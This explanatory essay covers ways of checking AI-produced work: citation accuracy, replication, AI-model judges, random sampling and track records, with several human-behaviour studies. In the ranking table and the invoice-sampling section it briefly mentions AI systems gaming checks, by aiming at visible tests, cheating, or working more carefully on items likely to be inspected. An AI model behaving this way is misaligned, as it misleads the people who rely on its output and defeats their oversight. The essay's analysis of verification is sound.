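Checking that a work exists is the easiest part, because software can compare a list of references with a library catalogue. But most false claims about real papers would pass. Suppose an AI-written report contains this sentence:

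"METR found that half of the AI patches that pass their tests do not fix the bug."

The sentence cites a real study by METR, and a link to it would work, but the sentence misreports the result. The study found that maintainers wouldn't merge about half of the patches, and some of those did fix the bug. A busy reader who opened the link and saw the right topic and the word "half" could easily miss the mistake.

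People misreported sources long before AI. Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas pooled studies of citations in medical journals and reported in 2025 that about 17% of the citations misrepresented the cited work, roughly half of those seriously. It is therefore fair to compare an AI-written report with a human-written one that also contains errors.

The best way to make this check easier is to ask for the exact passage that supports each claim. The reader can then search for the passage in the source and compare it with the claim, which takes about a minute instead of an hour. This is less useful for claims such as "no trial has found a benefit", which no single passage can establish. A quoted passage can also mislead when the next paragraph qualifies it.

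A work can exist and say exactly what the citation claims, yet still be wrong. The Swedish preprints about bixonimania, an invented disease, were real documents, but an accurate summary of them would have been false as a statement about medicine. To judge reliability, a reader has to look at how the evidence was collected and whether anyone else has confirmed it. METR's study, for example, relied on four maintainers from three projects, which makes it good evidence that tests miss a lot but weak evidence of exactly how much.

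### Rerunning an analysis and repeating an experiment

People can check an AI's data analysis by running the same code on the same data. If they get the published numbers, those numbers follow from the data and nobody invented or miscopied them, but what people conclude from them about the world can still be false.

Suppose a drug does nothing, and an AI system looks for a benefit in 20 separate groups of patients. If each group has a 5% chance of appearing to benefit by luck alone, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

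If the AI reports only the group that appeared to benefit, anyone who reruns the code on the same data will get the same result. In a new set of patients, that group would appear to benefit only 5% of the time. Collecting new data to test the claim itself is called replication.

Human research shows why the difference between rerunning an analysis and replicating a study matters. Abel Brodeur and colleagues organised reruns of 110 recent papers from leading economics and political science journals, and reported in 2024 that more than 85% of the results could be reproduced from the original data and code. They also found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, so rerunning is worth the effort. Replications, which collect new data, have often gone much worse. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported on its repeats of 100 published experiments.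 Results were statistically significant in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats.

These figures come from different fields, and a repeated experiment can fail to reproduce a result because it was too small or because the conditions had changed. Still, a reader who knew only that a psychology result followed from its data would have had little reason to expect it to replicate.

Some useful checks go further than a rerun but stop short of a replication. People can try other reasonable choices in the analysis, such as excluding different patients, and see whether the result holds. They can also ask for a record of every analysis the AI tried, of which there may be thousands. The strongest protection is to commit to an analysis before anyone sees the data.

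#### A prediction tested in cells

In October 2025 Google and Yale University described a laboratory test of a hypothesis from an AI model. Many tumours escape the immune system because their cells display too few of the protein fragments that immune cells recognise. The researchers wanted a drug that would make the cells display more fragments, but only where a little interferon, an immune signal, was already present.

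Their model, C2S-Scale, simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs. It predicted that silmitasertib, an experimental cancer drug, would have a strong effect with interferon and little without it. The researchers said nobody had reported this effect for silmitasertib.

They then treated a type of human cell that the model hadn't seen in training. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on the display, and a low dose of interferon alone had a modest one. Together, the two drugs increased the display by about 50%.

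The cells could have responded differently, so testing them was a better check than rerunning the model, which could only have repeated its prediction. The prediction also covered when the drug would fail as well as when it would work, and a lucky guess is less likely to get both right. After this result, a reader has little reason to trust the hypothesis less because a model proposed it. The reader would still want to know how many other predictions the team tried, for the same reason as with the 20 groups of patients.

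The team that built the model ran the experiment on cells in a dish. Another laboratory could repeat it, but only a trial in patients could show whether the treatment helps them. Most cancer drugs promising enough to reach human trials fail. The industry group BIO estimated from 2011 to 2020 data that only about 5% would eventually win approval.

### Asking another AI

People who can't check a piece of AI work themselves often give it to one or more other models. If five models agree that an argument is sound, their agreement may be weaker evidence than agreement among five separate reviewers.

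Suppose five models are each wrong about 20% of claims. If their mistakes were independent, all five would be wrong about the same claim only 0.03% of the time. But if they always made the same mistakes, all five would be wrong 20% of the time, and the other four would add nothing. You can't tell from five matching answers which situation applies.

Real models are probably somewhere in between. They learn from much of the same text and go through similar training, so they tend to pick up the same misconceptions. For example, Iyengar's eight AI judges agreed on wrong answers to mathematics problems far more often than independent judges would have.

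The same problem is worse when a model checks its own work. When experts reviewed the answers to Erdős's problems that Google DeepMind's system had approved, they found that most were fundamentally flawed.

Telling an AI judge to be stricter doesn't necessarily make it better at telling sound work from weak work. When researchers had twelve leading models assess proposals for machine-learning research, the models rated 74% of the weak proposals as sound. A harsher prompt reduced this to about 20%, but the models then rated only 36% of the sound proposals as sound. If half of the proposals were sound, one rated sound under the harsher prompt would have about a 64% chance of being so.

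An AI reviewer is more useful when it can examine more than a paper's text, because it can't discover from the text alone that a reported experiment never ran. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reviews papers, with a review that also considers the underlying materials. It concludes that the Stanford system can't be trusted on its own and that the broader review revealed three kinds of failure.

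#### Judging research ideas

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good research ideas from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research. For each question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. To get reliable labels, the benchmark kept only judgements that the researchers were strongly confident in, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs.

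The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would do so in 77%, based on a comparison of scores from the researchers in the opposite discussion pair. A more common method gave 83% but could cover only 50 of the pairs.

With so few pairs, the model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. It is clearly below the human estimate and may be no better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

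The labels in *TASTE* are opinions, because nobody carried out the research to see which proposals worked. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A LessWrong reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the model did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The reader doubted that the people or the model had enough time or information for a considered opinion. The study therefore shows that these models predict experts' preferences poorly, but not that they have poor judgement.

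Models do much better when experiments can correct them. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts the same eight open-ended problems in AI research. Participants chose experiments, a separate AI agent ran them, and the participants used the results to decide what to try next. Scores depended on measured performance, not on anyone's opinion of the ideas. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, could match the best expert attempts with less than half as much computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. With only eight problems, the size of the computing advantage is uncertain, and the model was plausibly between about 1.2 and 4.4 times as efficient as the experts.

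The results don't conflict, because Sherburn gave the models a problem to solve, whereas TASTE asked which of two proposals was better. Together they suggest that someone with a promising idea should give more weight to an AI's experiments than to its praise of the idea.

### Ranking the checks

Passing a check should persuade a reader most when wrong claims rarely pass it. The checks below are listed from strongest to weakest, assuming that someone other than the producer did the checking.

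| Check | What a pass supports | How a wrong claim can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| An independent team repeats the experiment with new data, using an analysis fixed in advance | The effect is real in similar conditions | Both experiments have the same flaw in their design |
| Code passes hidden tests written by someone who knows the job | The code does what the user needs in the cases tested | The fault appears only in a case nobody thought of |
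| A cited passage matches the claim | The source says this | The source is wrong |
| Code passes visible tests | The code works on those inputs | The producer aimed at the tests |
| Rerunning an analysis gives the same numbers | The numbers follow from the data | The producer tried many analyses and reported the best |
| Several AI models agree | The claim has no fault that all of them would notice | The models share a misconception |
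| The cited work exists | The reference is not invented | The work doesn't support the claim |

This order is a judgement, and particular cases can change it. A matching passage from a large, well-run trial deserves more weight than a replication with a dozen volunteers. Visible tests belong near the bottom if the model that wrote the code often cheats. Agreement between AI models might rank higher on a subject where someone has measured how often they are wrong together.

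Failing a check can be much more informative than passing it. Confirming that a cited work exists hardly raises a reader's confidence, but an invented reference is a good reason to distrust whoever submitted it.

Some work mostly can't be checked in these ways. For example, nobody can test a forecast about 2035 today. People can check the figures it starts from and how accurate the same system's earlier forecasts were, but that record is evidence about the system and is little help in finding a flaw in this particular forecast.

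Philosophical arguments are hard to check for another reason. A proof assistant can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises once someone has written the argument in a formal language. But philosophers who disagree about whether it is wrong to eat animals usually dispute a premise rather than the logic, and no experiment or test can show which of them is right.

Advice often mixes claims people can check with claims they can't. If an AI recommends someone take a job in another city, they can confirm the salary and the rent. But whether the move is a good idea also depends on how much they would miss their friends, and if they go, they will never find out how staying would have turned out.

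## When reliance is reasonable without checking everything

A check gives people a reason to trust an answer only after somebody has run it. Experiments suggest that people often accept a chatbot's answer without checking it, even when a check would take seconds. But nobody has time to check everything, so people also need good reasons to trust work they haven't checked.

### How often people check

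In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested people on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people each tried seven such puzzles, and 238 of them could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time.

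People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when set to be wrong. Those with access were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender".

They add that surrender isn't always irrational, and their figures support this. Averaged over both kinds of puzzle, people with the chatbot solved about 51%, slightly more than people working alone. Someone who couldn't check its answers would therefore have gained a little by consulting even this unreliable chatbot. But these people could have checked, keeping most of the benefit and avoiding much of the harm.

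*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports experiments that asked people about small details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, and people could decline to answer any of them. In one experiment, people declined 44% of the time without the AI and 3% of the time when they could ask it. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while the average confidence rating rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

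Both teams arranged for the AI to give wrong answers, so their results show how people respond to wrong answers but not how often people get them. Participants who were used to good answers from a chatbot had some reason to expect another.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, along with a chatbot's answers and a web search button. Three of the answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded which sites people visited. 82 people looked at ordinary websites for every question, and 63 never did.

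People were no more likely to look when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Their general trust in chatbots was a much better predictor. Visiting ordinary websites didn't predict better answers either, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which websites were confusing or disagreed. One question asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the mosquito. A quick search would confirm that mosquitoes cause enormous numbers of deaths, but they don't eat people. (The right answer was a tigress.)

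### When an explanation helps

Chatbots often explain their answers, but this doesn't necessarily make mistakes easier to catch. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only if it lets them verify the answer. Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze. If it draws the path, anyone can see whether the path crosses a wall. If it only describes how it searched, people have to solve the maze themselves or take its word.

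Many AI explanations show which parts of the input influenced the answer, but these explanations can sound reasonable even when the answer is wrong. For example, an AI might call a film review positive and highlight a sentence praising the special effects, even though the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In all five tasks where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it was also true without the explanation, when people saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because five tasks is a small number and Fok and Weld did the sorting after the results were known.

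If people can verify answers easily, even a poor AI can help them. Fok and Weld imagine a person who identifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that identifies only 10%. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept those answers and work out the rest alone. Their accuracy becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

Explanations that people can't verify may do harm. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on a chatbot, while links to sources helped them reject its wrong answers. But links help only if people use them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which reports an experiment on how AI should display its uncertainty, quotes a participant who didn't verify an answer because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

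### When other people do the checking

Being able to check AI output isn't a reason to trust it if nobody has checked it. Suppose an AI-written report has 40 links and nobody has opened any of them. The links would make mistakes easier to find, but nobody has used them to rule any out. The report is as likely to be right as other reports of its kind with unopened links.

There is an exception when other people check the work and would report a failure. Suppose half of all claims of some kind are wrong, and there is an 80% chance that somebody will publicly expose a wrong one within a month. If a month passes without a complaint, the claim is about 83% likely to be right. If the chance of exposure were only 5%, a month without a complaint would raise the probability from 50% to just 51%.

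People who hadn't run Lean themselves could therefore trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because dozens of others had rebuilt it and would have been eager to announce a failure. A lack of reported errors in an obscure paper among OpenAI's 722 is much weaker evidence that the paper is correct, because perhaps nobody has checked it.

People can also wrongly assume that somebody else has looked. Peer reviewers, for example, missed the invented references in the NeurIPS papers.

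### Checking a random sample

Someone with a large batch of similar work can check a random sample of it. Suppose a company uses an AI to copy the totals from 20,000 invoices into its accounts. An employee picks 300 at random, compares them with the originals and finds no mistakes. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate an upper limit on the error rate, by dividing 3 by the number of items checked. Here the limit is 1%, so the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 200 totals are wrong. If the employee had checked only 100 invoices and found no mistakes, the limit would be about 3%.

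The rule comes from asking how high the error rate could be before a sample with no mistakes became surprising. If a share p of the totals is wrong, the chance that n random ones are all right is:

(1 − p)^n

The chance that all n randomly chosen totals are right falls to 5% when p, the share of all totals that are wrong, is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, if 3% of the totals were wrong, 100 random ones would all be right only 4.8% of the time. If the employee finds one mistake among the 100, the upper limit on the error rate rises from about 3% to just under 5%.

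At two minutes each, checking 300 invoices takes ten hours. Checking all 20,000 would take about four months of full-time work.

The sample has to be random. Suppose 5% of the invoices are handwritten, and the AI misreads half of those. Then 500 totals are wrong, but an employee who checks 300 typed invoices from the top of the pile will find none of them. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 handwritten invoices, with seven or eight mistakes. The employee should also choose the sample after the AI has finished, so that the AI can't process those invoices more carefully than the rest.

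The employee also has to notice the mistakes. If they spot only half, finding none in 300 invoices puts the error rate below about 2%, not 1%.

A sample can also go out of date when the company changes its model. Yazan and colleagues planned to reuse questions that earlier models answered badly, but found that current models got most of them right. An update can also make a model worse at a particular job, so the company should take a new sample after each change.

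Random samples often miss rare, expensive mistakes. Suppose the AI adds three zeros to one invoice total in every 1,000, and each such mistake costs £100,000. The batch would contain about 20 of these mistakes, costing £2 million, but a random sample of 300 would miss them all 74% of the time. To be confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, the employee would need to check 300,000 invoices without finding a mistake, far more than the company has. It would be better to check every unusually large payment.

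### Trusting a process with a good record

The company trusts the invoices nobody has examined because the AI did well on the sample that was checked. The philosophical view behind this is reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people can't explain how their brains recognise a friend's face, but they can still be justified in believing they have seen her.

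In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this view to computer simulations, which can involve too many calculations for anyone to follow. They discuss four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: tests of the program and its results, checks on whether the results hold up when the assumptions change, its past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

*Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the argument to algorithms in general. It maintains that people can justifiably believe an algorithm's output without seeing how the algorithm works. One of its examples is an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. If its verdicts are often wrong, people shouldn't believe one even when they can see exactly how the algorithm reached it.

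Reliability alone isn't much help to someone deciding what to trust. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence of his power. Norman suddenly comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, but he seems to have no better reason to believe it than someone who is guessing. A person who trusts a reliable AI without knowing its track record is in much the same position.

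People can use an AI for a long time without learning how often it is right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI. For the first four, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the unhelpful AI persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Someone who has used a chatbot for years but rarely found out which answers were wrong may therefore have a strong impression of its accuracy with little evidence for it.

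The record also has to cover the right process, since an AI that summarises contracts well may be bad at noticing missing clauses. Deciding which process counts is hard because people can describe the process behind any belief broadly or narrowly, and its reliability depends on the description. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Maintainers at curl face it when they choose which record to compare a report with.

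#### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Few AI systems have as good a record as the one tested in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each woman's X-rays. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one that used AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI estimated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas. Most women's X-rays then went to one radiologist, and those of the women at highest risk went to two.

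Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women who didn't have cancer, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors. The other cancers were "interval" cancers, diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one was due, or within two years. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives their rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that the AI procedure wasn't meaningfully worse, and it saved radiologists work.

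The benefit to patients is less certain than the 80.5% suggests. These figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. So the AI procedure found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers may have grown so slowly that they would have caused no trouble before the next screening, or perhaps ever.

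Even so, doctors who use this procedure can rely on it without checking the AI's reasoning in each case. The researchers compared the procedure with what doctors would otherwise have done, then waited to see which cancers the screening had missed. Those results are far better evidence of its reliability than an explanation of why the AI gave one woman a high score.

The evidence covers the AI and the radiologists working together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that this kind of joint performance can help justify trust in what a human-AI team produces. The evidence doesn't show whether a hospital could do without the radiologists. A hospital with different scanners, different patients or a newer version of the software would need its own evidence.

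A reliable procedure can also justify acting on a result even when it doesn't justify the most obvious conclusion from that result. For every 1,000 women screened with AI, doctors would recall about six with cancer and 15 without it. A woman who gets a recall letter probably doesn't have cancer, but doctors are still right to recall her because further tests can show whether she does.

### When somebody vouches for the work

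If an AI has no useful track record, a person can vouch for its work by putting their name to it. Readers can then question that person and hold them responsible for any errors. If the person has checked the work, readers can also reasonably take their word that it is right.

Suppose half of an AI's reports contain a serious mistake. A manager reads each one carefully, rejects 80% of the bad reports and signs all the good ones. A report she signs is then about 83% likely to be good. If she signs everything without reading it, the figure is 50%, the same as for any of the AI's reports. If she reads a random half of the reports and signs the rest unread, it is about 63%.

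Having something at stake makes people more careful, but perhaps not careful enough. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. This raised the share of wrong chatbot answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%, but people still followed most of the wrong answers. Marcoccia and colleagues paid people 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one and reminded them of this before every question. This raised how often people with access to the AI said "I don't know" from 2% to 8%. People with the same stakes but no AI said it 41% of the time.

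These were small sums, and an engineer who could lose her licence would probably take more care. But some lawyers have submitted judgments that an AI invented, even though they can face penalties for what they file. The sincerity of the person vouching doesn't help much either, because access to wrong answers made people in the film experiments far more confident.

Readers can learn more by asking what the person checked and how often that person rejects something. If half of the AI's reports are bad, a manager who approved the last 20 almost certainly approved some bad ones, because the chance that all 20 were good is about one in a million.

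It also helps if people vouch for something specific. "I opened all 40 links and corrected two claims" is more useful than "I stand behind this report", because a reader can open a few of the links and see whether the statement seems true.

### A recommendation nobody can check

Strategic advice is harder to check. Suppose the owner of six bakeries asks an AI whether to open a seventh in the next town. It recommends opening the shop and forecasts 260 customers a day. She can't find out whether this is right until the shop has been open for some time, but she doesn't have to accept or reject the advice as a whole.

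She can start with the parts she can check, such as the rent, the number of competitors and the arithmetic. If the shop's fixed costs are £18,000 a month and each customer brings in £3 after the cost of ingredients, it needs 6,000 customers a month, or about 200 a day. She can call the landlord to check the AI's figure for the rent.

She can't check the forecast of 260 customers, but she may be able to check earlier forecasts. Suppose the AI made ten for similar shops, and on average the shops attracted 20% fewer customers than forecast. Reducing 260 by 20% gives 208, so the new shop would barely cover its costs. Ten forecasts aren't many, and if their errors varied widely, 208 could also be badly wrong. If the AI has no such record, she would do better to start from how similar bakeries have done and give its forecast little weight.

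The owner should also compare the AI's forecasts with those of whoever would otherwise make them. Fok and Weld argue that relying on an AI is appropriate when people can expect it to do better than they would, even if it turns out to be wrong that time. If her own forecasts for her six shops were less accurate than the AI's, she has reason to prefer the AI's corrected figure to hers. But she probably knows better than the AI whether her managers could cope with another shop.

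How much confidence she needs depends on how easily she can back out. Suppose a successful shop would be worth £200,000 to her, but with a ten-year lease a failure would cost £300,000. On average, opening the shop pays only if its chance of success is above 60%. With a one-year lease at a higher rent, success might be worth £188,000 and failure might cost £50,000, so the chance of success would only need to be above about 21%. She could therefore reasonably sign the short lease on advice that is too uncertain to justify the long one.

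If she opens the shop, she should write down the forecast first and compare it with the number of customers who come. She would then have one more result to use when considering an eighth shop. She couldn't reverse a sale of the whole business, so she couldn't learn from it in this way and would need much stronger evidence than an AI's recommendation before selling.
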